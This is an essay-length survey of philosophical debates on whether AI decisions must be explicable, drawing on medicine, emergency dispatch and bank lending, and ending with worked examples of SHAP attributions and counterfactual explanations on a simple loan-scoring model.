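Plausible explanations have done harm as well. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. Researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying more often than those who were not. In both cases, patients would have been better off if doctors had relied less on plausible causal explanations and more on measured results.

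London concludes that developers should validate a medical system for a specific task, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. They should test it on data from varied settings, compare it with standard care in prospective trials (which follow patients forward in time) and keep auditing it afterwards. These measures resemble the expert group's auditability and communication about capabilities, but London does not treat them as second best. London argues that a general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice" when our knowledge of causes is poor.

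London also has an answer to the pneumonia model. The model's low risk estimate for patients with asthma was correct given the intensive care they usually received, but it was dangerous to use that estimate to judge who would be at risk without such care. London would therefore forbid that use until someone had validated the model for it. This explains the mistake well, but somebody still has to notice it, and examining what a model has learned is one way to do so.

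*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* offers the more practical reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and argues that designers should consider this preference when deciding what to build. A trial can show that a system's outputs are accurate, but patients benefit only if their doctors use those outputs, and use them well.

### Cheon's reply

Cheon accepts much of London's argument about medicines and also about diagnosis, where accuracy can take priority over explicability because errors have severe consequences. A prima facie duty is also different from the blanket preference that London criticizes. Cheon and London disagree about whether reliability would be enough in general.

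Cheon argues that reliability shows only that a system is competent, and that warranted trust also requires fairness and responsiveness to the people affected.

In the loan case, London's preferred evidence is weakest for refusals, which are the decisions that people contest and that Cheon cares about most. A bank can check the model's judgement of the applicants it accepted, but it normally never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. Medicine often avoids this difficulty. For example, a laboratory can examine tissue to find out whether a system's diagnosis of skin cancer was right.

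Still, unfairness and lack of explanation are different faults. An auditor can test for unfairness without a mechanistic explanation, by comparing how often the model wrongly predicts default among different groups of borrowers, or by changing the address on a thousand applications and checking whether the estimates change. Responsiveness, too, may depend more on what the bank does after a complaint than on what it knows about the model's layers. The expert group's separate requirement of accountability includes accessible redress, and a bank that reopened doubtful refusals would be more responsive than one that sent out excellent explanations but never reversed a decision. Cheon's reply refutes the idea that a good record of predictions is sufficient, but it leaves open how far the other requirements, such as fairness and responsiveness, call for an explanation rather than a different kind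 of test.

### Computational reliabilism

London's medical examples suggest that people can be justified in trusting a process they cannot explain. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) try to set out when such trust is justified. They adopt computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had developed for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. On this account, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process whose earlier results were right by luck.

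Everything then depends on how people can tell a reliable system from a lucky one. The theory offers four indicators, which are easiest to see in Durán and Jongsma's imaginary system for calculating doses of chemotherapy:

- Verification and validation. Developers compare the program's solutions with solutions they already know to be correct, and compare its results with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis. They investigate whether a recommended dose reflects central features of the model or is an artefact of some simplification.
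- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, including how people designed, coded and ran earlier systems.
- Expert knowledge. Oncologists judge whether the doses make sense and have the final say.

Reliability in this sense depends on where a system is used. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Likewise, a bank could not show that its system is reliable just by citing its supplier's tests on another country's borrowers.

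The formal definition is undemanding, since a process can do better than chance and still fail often. A system that gave the right dose three times out of four would yield trustworthy results most of the time, but no hospital should use it. Some other standard has to determine how reliable a system must be. The expert group's scale of severity could do this, which is one reason to read the guidelines and the theory together.

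Durán and Jongsma also criticize the alternative, at least in its post-hoc form. Suppose a hospital cannot understand its skin cancer model, so it uses a second program to show how the size, shape and colour of a mole led to the diagnosis. The hospital now needs a reason to trust the second program. That program produces an attractive heatmap, but it may have ignored something important, and the hospital might understand it no better than the first. Using a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

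This is a serious problem for anyone who trusts an explanation tool without evidence, but it does not affect a model simple enough for people to read directly. And if testing can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic model, it should also be able to justify trust in an opaque explanation tool. Durán and Jongsma first say that their theory does not require transparency, but later describe transparency as a further indicator that is necessary, although not sufficient, for establishing reliability. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second makes their position less of an alternative to explicability than the first suggests.

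A justified belief in an AI system's result is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm but disagree about which risk to take, and a better explanation of its inner workings would not necessarily settle this. The parents need to hear about the two risks.

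Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but still see reasons for fear. They begin by distinguishing being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that several commentators questioned whether reliabilism can be an alternative to transparency and worried that it is insufficient for trust. The distinction between justified belief and justified action also matters for the flexible reading. An audit might establish that a loan model predicts defaults reliably without showing that the bank should refuse everyone above a certain risk. Managers chose that threshold, and they can give reasons for it even if the model is opaque.

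### Explanations for different questions

London and the reliabilists argue that we can do without an explanation in some cases. Explanatory pragmatists instead support varying the explanation, because they think what makes it good depends on who asks for it and what they want to do with it. The expert group's call for explanations adapted to the stakeholder is pragmatist in this sense. A pragmatist would give a loan applicant and an engineer different explanations, but would not conclude that either can go without one.

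The view needs a limit, because an explanation can satisfy the person who asked and still be false. An applicant who is told that their income was too low may accept this even if their address decided the outcome. Explanations should serve what the applicant is trying to achieve, such as correcting an error or succeeding next time, and a false explanation frustrates that purpose even if the applicant is satisfied with it.

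Zerilli and colleagues defend a specific version of this idea for AI systems that replace or assist human decision-makers. They believe people should have some right to an explanation, but think regulators often ask for the wrong kind. When a judge or an official explains a decision, we expect the kind of reasons that justify an action, usually a few considerations and a defence of the most important one, rather than a description of the brain processes that led to the decision. Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms should meet the same standard and that asking more of them is a double standard.

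Part of their evidence is that people are opaque too. They quote a researcher on lending who thinks that human credit checkers decide largely from the first few seconds and how much they like the applicant, so that a well-groomed young person does better than a dishevelled one. A loan officer influenced in this way could later sincerely cite the applicant's finances as the reason, because people are often mistaken about their motives and good at inventing reasons after the fact.

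To describe the right level of explanation, Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three stances. We can explain a thing's behaviour by its material constitution (the physical stance), by how its parts work together (the design stance), or by beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Taking the intentional stance, we might say that Mary stayed at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. This gives us the information we want, which a catalogue of her brain states would not. It also has the features that people look for in everyday explanations, since it explains why she stayed in rather than going out and picks out the causes that matter.

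Zerilli and colleagues want schematic explanations of a computer's decisions, at a level comparable to explanations that cite beliefs and desires, but they do not insist that the computer literally has either. For the loan model, such an explanation would resemble the reasons a loan officer might give. In their view, an explanation too long or technical for ordinary practical reasoning is not even an ideal to aim for. For decisions about people, this comes close to the strong claim.

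Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises and rejects it. The premises are that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If loan officers favour well-dressed applicants without realising it, that is a reason to want better from them rather than to accept the same from the AI that replaces them. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further and defends a double standard, identifying two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

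Scale seems to be one reason to ask more of a model than of a human decision-maker. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants that officer handles, while a bank may apply one model to every applicant it has. Giving a reason can also make a person's decisions more consistent, but it does not automatically do this for a model's. An officer who cites irregular income can expect a colleague to ask why another applicant with irregular income got a loan, and may have to change one of the two decisions. If a program generates the same explanation for a model's output, the explanation places no constraint on the model unless somebody checks it against how the model treats other cases. Zerilli and colleagues are right about the form of explanation that suits an applicant, but their comparison with people does not show that the institution need do nothing more than provide one.

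Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, contrasts two approaches to explanation. One view is that we should seek intentional explanations when AI replaces human decision-makers. The other approach comes from the philosophy of science, where many philosophers hold that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the mechanism that produces it. This approach implies that understanding an AI system's inner workings helps in many cases where people want a scientific explanation. Halina does not think that either approach suits every case.

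Suppose economists obtained the bank's model because it predicts defaults better than any existing theory of debt. A statement of the considerations for and against one applicant would not help them much. They would want to know what the model had learned about borrowers that the theories leave out, and they might have to examine its intermediate layers to find out. The applicant could reasonably ignore this and ask the bank to justify the refusal.

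## The case against a principle of explicability for AI

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, rejects any principle that requires AI to be explicable. Robbins argues that such a principle would rule out many harmless systems and, where an explanation is due, would leave no reason to use machine learning. Robbins still accepts that a bank should be able to say why it refused a loan, and that explainable AI can be useful.

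### Control and reasons

Robbins begins by asking which ethical problem the principle should solve. It might help investigators find out what went wrong after a harm, for instance after a self-driving car swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers. Robbins thinks this purpose is too narrow, because someone whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a loan may never discover the error and so would not know to ask about it. Robbins concludes that the main purpose must be control over the decision itself. The term Robbins uses, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and here means a person's ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule what an algorithm decides. Robbins does not claim that this is the best definition of control, only that people who demand explicability assume it. That is doubtful of Floridi and colleagues, who also wanted explanations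 in order to assign blame and arrange redress afterwards.

To have this kind of control, people need to know why an algorithm made its decision, not only how. When Robbins's daughter hits her brother, it does not help to hear that she raised her right arm and moved it forward quickly. If she says that he took her favourite toy, she has given a reason, and a parent can decide whether it was a good one. In 2015, Google's software labelled a photograph of two young black people as gorillas. Robbins doubts that anyone would have been satisfied to hear that the image correlated with training images carrying that label, because people wanted to know what about this photograph had led to the label. A good track record does not explain a particular decision either, just as the skill of the world's best heart surgeon does not explain why the surgeon left a sponge inside a patient.

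Robbins asks for an explanation that gives the reasons that actually produced the output. A chess player might choose a move because it makes the board look balanced, and the move might happen to be the best one available. The move is justified, but nobody should rely on that player's advice about the next one.

*Justifiability and AI* distinguishes motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. On its view, an institution that uses AI needs good normative reasons for its decisions but does not need the motivating ones. Similarly, an appeal court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and normally does not investigate what really moved the judge. But an institution that ignores motivating reasons could miss a flaw that affects other decisions. Suppose a bank's loan model refuses a heavily indebted applicant because of their postcode.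 The bank could defend that refusal by citing the debts, and then go on to refuse the applicant's solvent neighbours.

### Decisions and decision-makers

Robbins gives the example of his daughter, who should explain why she hit her brother but need not explain why she suddenly started dancing. The need for an explanation comes from the action and the harm it can do, so it would be odd to conclude that children in general must be explicable. By the same reasoning, a bank should explain refusing a loan whether the decision came from a loan officer, a list of rules or a neural network, but AlphaGo's opponent is not entitled to an explanation of the program's moves.

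Many statements of the principle limit it to certain decisions, such as Floridi and colleagues' "socially significant decisions". Robbins thinks that anyone who adds such a limit has accepted his objection, because once they have specified which decisions need explanations, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

*Justifiability and AI* endorses the idea that explanations attach to decisions, and this idea is a good argument against requiring all AI to be explicable. But a general duty sometimes needs a special rule when a technology makes the duty easy to breach. Food sellers have a general duty not to poison their customers, for example, but rules about refrigeration still make sense. A manager can ask a loan officer for reasons after a refusal. If the bank uses an opaque model instead, it may be too late to ask by then, so the bank has to consider explanations when it chooses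 the system.

Robbins also worries that the principle would push designers towards weaker, hand-written programs for tasks that need no explanation. For example, banks use machine learning to detect card fraud. The system blocks the card until the customer confirms the payment. Because the customer makes the final decision, Robbins sees no reason to care about anything except how well the system performs. A traveller whose card is blocked abroad might not consider the harm trivial, but would probably still prefer a quick way to unblock it to an explanation of the model's reasoning.

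### The cardiac-arrest detector

Robbins's most interesting example of a harmless system listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when the caller's speech suggests a cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it is 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and detects arrests 30 seconds faster on average. At worst, Robbins argues, it misses an arrest that the operator would have missed anyway. On this view, people should judge the system by its accuracy and not by its reasons, and a principle of explicability would deprive them of the system. In a footnote, Robbins acknowledges Seumas Miller's concern that operators may start to assume there is no arrest unless the system alerts them.

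Operators certainly need help, because they fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the initial call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. But a later trial complicates the claims that the detector is harmless and that accuracy is the right measure.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the system at Copenhagen's emergency service. The model analysed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. When it flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, the computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The researchers compared the two groups on 654 calls about arrests confirmed by a national registry. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that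 was not statistically significant. In both groups, they took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest.

Across all the calls it analysed, the model detected 85.0% of the arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Dispatchers in both trial groups did better than that, presumably because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which may have been easier to recognise. The caller gets instructions for resuscitation only if the dispatcher acts on the alert, and in 22 calls the dispatcher received a correct alert but still did not recognise the arrest. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, since Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Even so, it shows that a detector can outperform people without clearly improving what they do.

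Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that the lack of an explanation could have been an important reason for the dispatchers' reluctance, since they had no way to tell whether an alert was right. But no study has investigated why they ignored the alerts, and Hildt also mentions insufficient training and the number of false alarms. The false alarms alone may explain their reluctance. Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions, and a dispatcher who had noticed this would have good reason to be sceptical. Showing the words that triggered each alert might help dispatchers pick out the correct ones, or it might only slow them down. A trial comparing alerts with and without the words could settle this.

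The false alarms also count against the claim that the system cannot cause harm. Robbins considers only the arrests it misses. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, the service would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. Hildt notes that this could take resources away from other patients. The model was also limited in handling callers who had accents or did not speak Danish. Miller's concern remains untested, because the trial randomised only calls on which the model raised an alarm and so could not show how dispatchers behave when it raises no alarm.

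Robbins admits that it would be very hard to establish that an algorithm carries no risk. In *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that nobody can evaluate the risk without considering explainability. Their example is an algorithm that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. It could be biased against some group of patients and harm them through delay, even though it seems harmless because the radiologist eventually reads every scan. This example gives good reason to doubt quick assurances that a system is low-risk, but Cortese and colleagues overstate the role of explanation. A hospital could compare waiting times and outcomes between groups, much as the Copenhagen researchers counted false alarms, without knowing why the algorithm ranked anyone as it did.

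### The catch

Robbins agrees that someone must be able to explain a decision that can do serious harm. But Robbins argues that anyone who can use the explanation does not need machine learning.

A loan model's explanations might show that it rejected one applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and accepted another for having low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. The loan officer can tell that the first decision is unacceptable and the second is fine, but only by already knowing which considerations are acceptable. In that case, Robbins argues, the bank could have written those considerations into an ordinary program. If nobody knows which considerations are acceptable, the explanation doesn't help. For example, a program that paints modern art could give a reason for every brushstroke, but nobody would have grounds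 for rejecting any of those reasons.

*Justifiability and AI* replies in a footnote that people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and admission-test scores, but not know which combination of the two selects the most talented students. It could use machine learning to find that combination.

This is a sound reply to the argument as Robbins states it, but it does little to support opaque models. With only two inputs, the school could fit a simple formula to past students' results and publish the weights. The formula would come from data, and anyone could read it. Robbins considers only hand-written rules and opaque machine learning, but could accept this option and still advise the school against a black box. A stronger counterexample would involve considerations that people can judge but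 cannot reduce to a few numbers.

Medical images seem to provide one. Suppose a tool highlights the part of a photograph that most affected a skin cancer diagnosis. A dermatologist can see whether the tool highlighted the edge of the mole or a ruler beside it, and knows that only the edge is relevant. But the dermatologist couldn't write a program that finds irregular edges in photographs, and Robbins acknowledges that malignant moles are hard to describe in words. So a person may be able to evaluate a reason without being able to write it down as a rule.

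People can also recognise bad reasons without having a complete list of good ones. The loan officer doesn't need a theory of creditworthiness to reject an applicant's height as a reason. Since Robbins defines control partly as the ability to overrule a decision, being able to reject bad reasons already gives the officer some control.

The amount of control this gives depends on how many of the model's reasons are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Robbins imagines a diagnostic system that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor could not immediately tell whether this made sense. Researchers could test whether the colour is correlated with the disease and, if it is, write it into a conventional program. This works for a single clue but would not be practical for a model that combines thousands of weak ones. The bank could disregard any reason that its staff cannot defend, but if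 most of the model's reasons were of this kind, the model would be of little use.

The catch is a good argument against using opaque models when a decision depends on a manageable number of considerations that people can state, which is probably true of much ordinary lending. It does not show that explicable machine learning is always redundant.

### Explanations that nobody can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, concludes that post-hoc explanations of individual outputs have no ethical value.

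The argument begins with whether people can verify an output. Anyone can look at a photograph to see whether it contains a cat, and a biopsy can establish whether a mole is cancerous. In games, the result can vindicate a move. People thought AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was strange or even bad until the rest of the game showed how good it was. But nobody can verify that a hiring algorithm has chosen the best candidate. Even if the person does well in the job, someone the employer rejected might have done better. Robbins calls such outputs "ideals". Generated text and images are not verifiable either, in the sense that a poem or a picture is not correct or incorrect, although people can check factual claims in a text.

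Robbins thinks that verifiable outputs don't ethically require an explanation because checking them gives people all the control they need. If a biopsy shows that a mole is cancerous, it hardly matters which edge pattern led the algorithm to suspect it. Choosing an ideal is different because people need to evaluate the considerations behind the choice. A faithful explanation would be valuable here, but Robbins argues that nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful.

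Models are useful because they find patterns people cannot articulate, but an explanation has to translate those patterns into human language. People who read the explanation cannot judge whether the translation is right, just as someone who knows no German cannot judge whether a German sentence means "have a nice day". Robbins also compares the situation to asking an outside committee why a hiring committee chose a candidate, when the outsiders know only who applied and who got the job. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues that researchers can show explanation methods work well in simple cases where nobody really needs them, but that whatever they can guarantee for deep neural networks is of little use.

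Robbins allows that explanations have some epistemic value. If an explanation suggests that an unexpected feature helps to identify skin cancer, researchers can investigate the feature. The explanation need not describe the model accurately, because the research will show whether the feature is useful. Robbins does not extend this to hiring. A committee member who proposes a criterion can defend it to colleagues, whereas an algorithm that only points to a criterion adds nothing to the discussion.

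Parts of this argument are persuasive, especially the warning against treating a plausible explanation as proof that a model is fair. But verification is possible less often than Robbins suggests. A biopsy checks the moles that the algorithm calls cancerous. If the algorithm wrongly calls a mole harmless, the doctor may send the patient home, and nobody finds out about the mistake until much later. The output the Copenhagen dispatchers received could also be verified, but not before they had to act. Control depends on whether the person making the decision can check the output in time.

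The translation analogy also makes explanations seem harder to test than they are. Someone who knows no German can still learn something about a translator by giving German speakers the translated instructions and watching whether they respond as expected. If income is given as the reason for a loan decision, an analyst can change the income and see whether the model's estimate changes. This test is incomplete, because inputs interact and the model may behave differently for other applications, but it can expose a bad explanation.

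Separating epistemic from ethical value so sharply is also a problem. If an explanation suggests that the loan model relies heavily on postcodes, the bank can treat this as a hypothesis, as the skin cancer researchers did, and test whether applicants from certain districts do worse when everything else is equal. If they do, the explanation has helped to uncover an injustice. Robbins is right that explanations cannot guarantee the absence of improper considerations, since a model might combine harmless-looking inputs into a proxy for race that nobody notices. But explanations are still useful if they reveal some of these considerations.

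Guarantees matter more when explanations are compulsory. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that explainability must meet certain conditions to be a moral requirement, and even more so to be a legal one, and that current approaches often fail to meet them. One can accept this and still think that a careful auditor should use current methods. Robbins advises avoiding black-box models whenever interpretability is required, which is close to the part of his catch that still holds.

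### Whether four principles are enough

Cortese and colleagues agree that explainability is important for AI ethics but deny that it is an ethical principle alongside the four from bioethics.

For Cortese and colleagues, a principle is a general norm that supports other moral standards. People want explanations so that they can avoid harm and treat others justly. Explainability is therefore an epistemic requirement, concerning what people must know before they can apply the real principles. Cortese and colleagues also think the demand for it can be derived from those principles. Respect for autonomy includes informed consent, which requires relevant information. Even the most basic rule of justice, that equals must be treated equally, requires some way to find out whether a system follows it. They note that Floridi had earlier written, with Matteo Turilli, that transparency was a "pro-ethical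 condition" rather than an ethical principle in itself.

When the most accurate diagnostic model is opaque, Cortese and colleagues would say that the designer faces a conflict between beneficence and whichever other principle makes an explanation necessary, rather than between beneficence and explicability. If no other principle requires one, as might be true of a system that optimises traffic lights, the lack of an explanation is not an ethical objection to the system.

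Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021), in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reach a similar conclusion for medicine by examining seven white papers on AI that radiological associations published between 2018 and 2020. All seven justified explicability, or something like it, partly on the grounds that AI systems are opaque. The French radiologists were particularly strict, holding that a physician who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use it, even as a second opinion. None of the papers referred to a five-principle framework, although the European Society of Radiology adapted Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

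Ursin and colleagues found that the associations' reasons mostly fit the existing principles. Preventing errors falls under non-maleficence, and helping patients give informed consent falls under autonomy. They add that a patient who is denied treatment may have a right to a justification as a matter of justice. They see a drawback in adding principles, because each one may carry less weight and the interactions become harder to follow. One proposal for nuclear medicine already has sixteen principles. But they concede that mentioning explicability separately has some value, because it reminds doctors that communicating with patients takes more than disclosing information.

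Seven documents from one specialty cannot show that the four principles cover every reason for wanting an explanation. The conceptual argument is stronger, and accepting it also prevents double counting, a practical advantage that its proponents do not emphasise. When the bank weighs the benefits of an opaque model against the drawbacks, it would count the same fault twice if it treated the missing explanation as both a failure to respect the applicant's autonomy and a breach of explicability.

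Adams defended the fifth principle in 2023, also with medicine in mind. Adams accepts that explicability serves the other four principles but argues that it can still be a principle itself. In the early version of Beauchamp and Childress's theory, principles occupied a middle level. People who disagreed about fundamental moral theory could still agree on them, and they were specific enough to guide practice. Explicability could have the same role, connecting the technical requirements for AI with the more general demands of ethics. Adams also cites as a precedent the philosopher Joseph DeMarco's "mutuality principle", which requires people to look for ways to make basic moral values enhance one another and so avoid conflicts between them. This principle is about the other four, and DeMarco argued that it could not be derived from them.

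Adams shows that critics rely on one conception of a principle when others are available. Explicability can therefore legitimately be called a principle, but it need not be. DeMarco's principle is itself only a proposal, and keeping accurate medical records also helps people fulfil the other four principles, but nobody calls it a fifth. Adams also claims that, on any plausible moral theory, it is reckless for professionals to use tools they know they cannot understand. London's example of aspirin is hard to reconcile with this claim unless understanding a tool can mean knowing when it works.

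The disagreement mainly affects who has to justify what. For Cortese and colleagues, a patient who objects to an opaque system must connect the objection to harm, autonomy or justice. If explicability is a principle, the hospital must justify the opacity from the start. The difference may be small in a hospital, because an opaque diagnosis nearly always raises a question about harm or consent. It would be larger for a bank whose model had passed every known test of accuracy and fairness.

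### Unexplained human decisions

Adams anticipates another objection, a dilemma for defenders of explicability. Doctors often rely on intuition and cannot reliably say why they reached a diagnosis. If explicability is a general principle of medical ethics, doctors violate it all the time. If it applies only to AI, it holds machines to a higher standard than people for no good reason.

Robbins avoids the dilemma by applying the same duty to a decision whether a person or an algorithm makes it. A dermatologist who decides to take a biopsy after looking at a mole normally does not have to explain what looked suspicious, so Robbins sees no reason to require more of an algorithm. Defenders of the fifth principle have less comfortable options. They could condemn ordinary medical practice, but Adams thinks this would be an overreach for a principle invented for AI. They could accept a double standard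 and defend it, as Günther and Kasirzadeh do, or deny that doctors and AI are equally opaque, as Adams does.

The argument draws on a 2022 paper by Uwe Peters. An experienced doctor may be unable to put the reasons for a judgement into words, but training, professional norms and colleagues have shaped how the doctor judges. Other people can examine these influences and often work out the reasons from them. An AI model also depends on human choices, such as how people label the data and where they set a threshold, but Adams thinks these choices do not link its outputs to socially tested reasons in the same reliable way. Insisting that the explanation come from the decision-maker, even when others could find it in the decision-maker's surroundings, would introduce a new double standard that also needs defending.

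Adams usefully corrects the view that doctors and AI models are equally opaque, but the contrast is less clear than Adams suggests. Professional norms can explain what doctors usually do without revealing why one doctor sent one patient home. They may also conceal a prejudice that the whole profession shares. And an AI model's surroundings are sometimes very informative. To understand why the pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of low risk, people first had to notice the pattern, and then had to look at the hospital as well as the model.

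Even if doctors are easier to explain than models, it does not follow that every model must be transparent. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientists always risk being wrong when they generalise from evidence, with or without AI, and that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system's results may be too demanding. But while a scientist can wait for others to repeat an experiment, a patient whom a hospital sends home based on an opaque estimate may not have time to wait for it to be checked.

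## What explanation methods reveal and whether people decide better with them

Robbins compared explanations of opaque models to translations that the reader cannot check. It helps to start with a model that anyone can check, because any fault in an explanation then comes from the method and not from the obscurity of the model. Suppose the bank gives each applicant a score:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income (in thousands) − debt ratio (in per cent)

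The debt ratio is the share of income that goes towards repaying debts. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 40. The average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 30, which gives a score of 45. The refused applicant has an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 45, which gives a score of 25.

### Attributing a low score

SHAP, a popular attribution method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these in 1953 to share out the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In the loan model, the inputs take the place of the players, and the gap between the applicant's score and the average score takes the place of the winnings. The credit for input *i* is

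$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is any group of inputs without *i*. *v(S)* is the average score when the inputs in *S* have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do across all applicants. The square bracket is the change in that average when *i* takes the applicant's value too. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average change over all possible orders of filling in the applicant's values.

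Two inputs can be changed in only two orders. Changing income to 40 first lowers the score from the average of 45 to 40, and changing the debt ratio to 45 then lowers it to 25. If the debt ratio changes first, the score falls from 45 to 30, and changing income then lowers it to 25. Either way, income contributes −5 and debt −15, which together account for the whole gap of 20 points.

These numbers are correct, but their meaning is narrower than the applicant might think, because they compare the applicant only with the average. If the bank compared the applicant with someone who had an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 30, and so only just qualified, income would contribute nothing and debt −15. The bank could therefore truthfully write in one letter that a low income hurt the application and in another that income made no difference.

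Attributions also hide interactions. Suppose the bank deducted another 10 points from anyone with an income below 45 and a debt ratio above 40. If the baseline is a single applicant with the average income and debt ratio, income would now contribute −10 and debt −20, because the formula splits the extra deduction equally between them. Nobody could tell from those two numbers that the extra deduction requires both conditions.

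Real models have more inputs, and the number of groups doubles with each one. Twenty inputs give more than a million groups, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a credit-scoring example in which two runs of the approximation with different random seeds produce different sets of "important" features. Leonelli considers instability a structural consequence of approximating a complex function with a simpler one, which seems too strong as a claim about all attribution. A bank can reduce sampling variation by taking a larger sample, although this would not settle which comparison it ought to make.

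### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for a counterfactual explanation into an optimisation problem. Given an applicant *x*, a program looks for an alternative applicant *x′* that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The model's output for the alternative applicant is *f(x′)*, the desired output is *y′* (here a score of 40), and *d* measures how far the alternative is from the real applicant. The weight *λ* sets how much reaching the target matters relative to staying close to the real applicant. If *λ* is too small, the best alternative misses the target. For example, if every point of debt ratio and every thousand of income counts as one unit of distance and *λ* is 1, the best alternative has a debt ratio of 30.5 and a score of 39.5, and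 the bank would still refuse that applicant. The program therefore raises *λ* until the alternative's score is close enough to the target.

The applicant could reach exactly 40 by either lowering the debt ratio to 30 or raising their income to 70. Which change is smaller depends on how the bank measures distance. In the units above, the debt change is smaller, at 15 compared with 30 for income. But if applicants typically differed by 30 thousand in income and only 10 points in debt ratio, the income change would equal one typical difference and the debt change one and a half, so the program would recommend earning more. The model doesn't determine which measure is right, and neither measure reflects whether this person can find a better job more easily than they can pay off a loan.

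A counterfactual explanation can also disclose more than the bank intends. Martens and colleagues point out that telling an applicant what income would have been enough reveals the bank's threshold. In this example, anyone who knew that the score was a weighted sum could use the two alternatives to work out exactly which combinations of income and debt the bank approves. The bank might object to disclosing this, but a consumer organisation might consider it the purpose of the explanation.

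Martens and colleagues also distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not creditworthy?" A counterfactual explanation answers only the first question. If the applicant lowers their debt ratio by moving a debt into a relative's name, their score will rise to 40, but they will be no more likely to repay.

### A postcode rule that true explanations leave out

Now suppose the model subtracts 10 points from applicants in certain postcodes, where 10% of applicants live. If most residents of those postcodes belong to one ethnic minority, the rule may be unlawful discrimination. The refused applicant lives elsewhere, so their score is still 25.

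Both counterfactuals still hold, since a debt ratio of 30 or an income of 70 would bring this applicant to 40. The attribution hardly changes either. The average score falls by one point to 44, because a tenth of applicants lose ten points each. Income still contributes −5 and debt −15, and postcode contributes +1, because this applicant avoids an average deduction of one point. Anyone reading that explanation would conclude that the postcode barely mattered and helped slightly.

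The people the rule harms may not discover it either. Someone in one of the listed postcodes with an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 30 scores 30, but would have scored 40 anywhere else. The bank can truthfully tell them that a debt ratio of 20 or an income of 60 would have been enough. A Shapley value would reveal more, because it would show postcode contributing −9, but the bank could choose to send only the counterfactual. Martens and colleagues call such explanations cherry-picked. In their example, a bank tells a woman that a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan would have secured approval, but intentionally does not tell her that being a man would also have secured it.

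An auditor would easily find the rule by comparing the groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them from the listed postcodes, and 30% of each group would score at least 40 but less than 50 without the deduction. Of these applicants, the bank approves all 270 from elsewhere and refuses all 30 from the listed postcodes. The auditor could also change only the postcode on each application and see the score change by 10 points.

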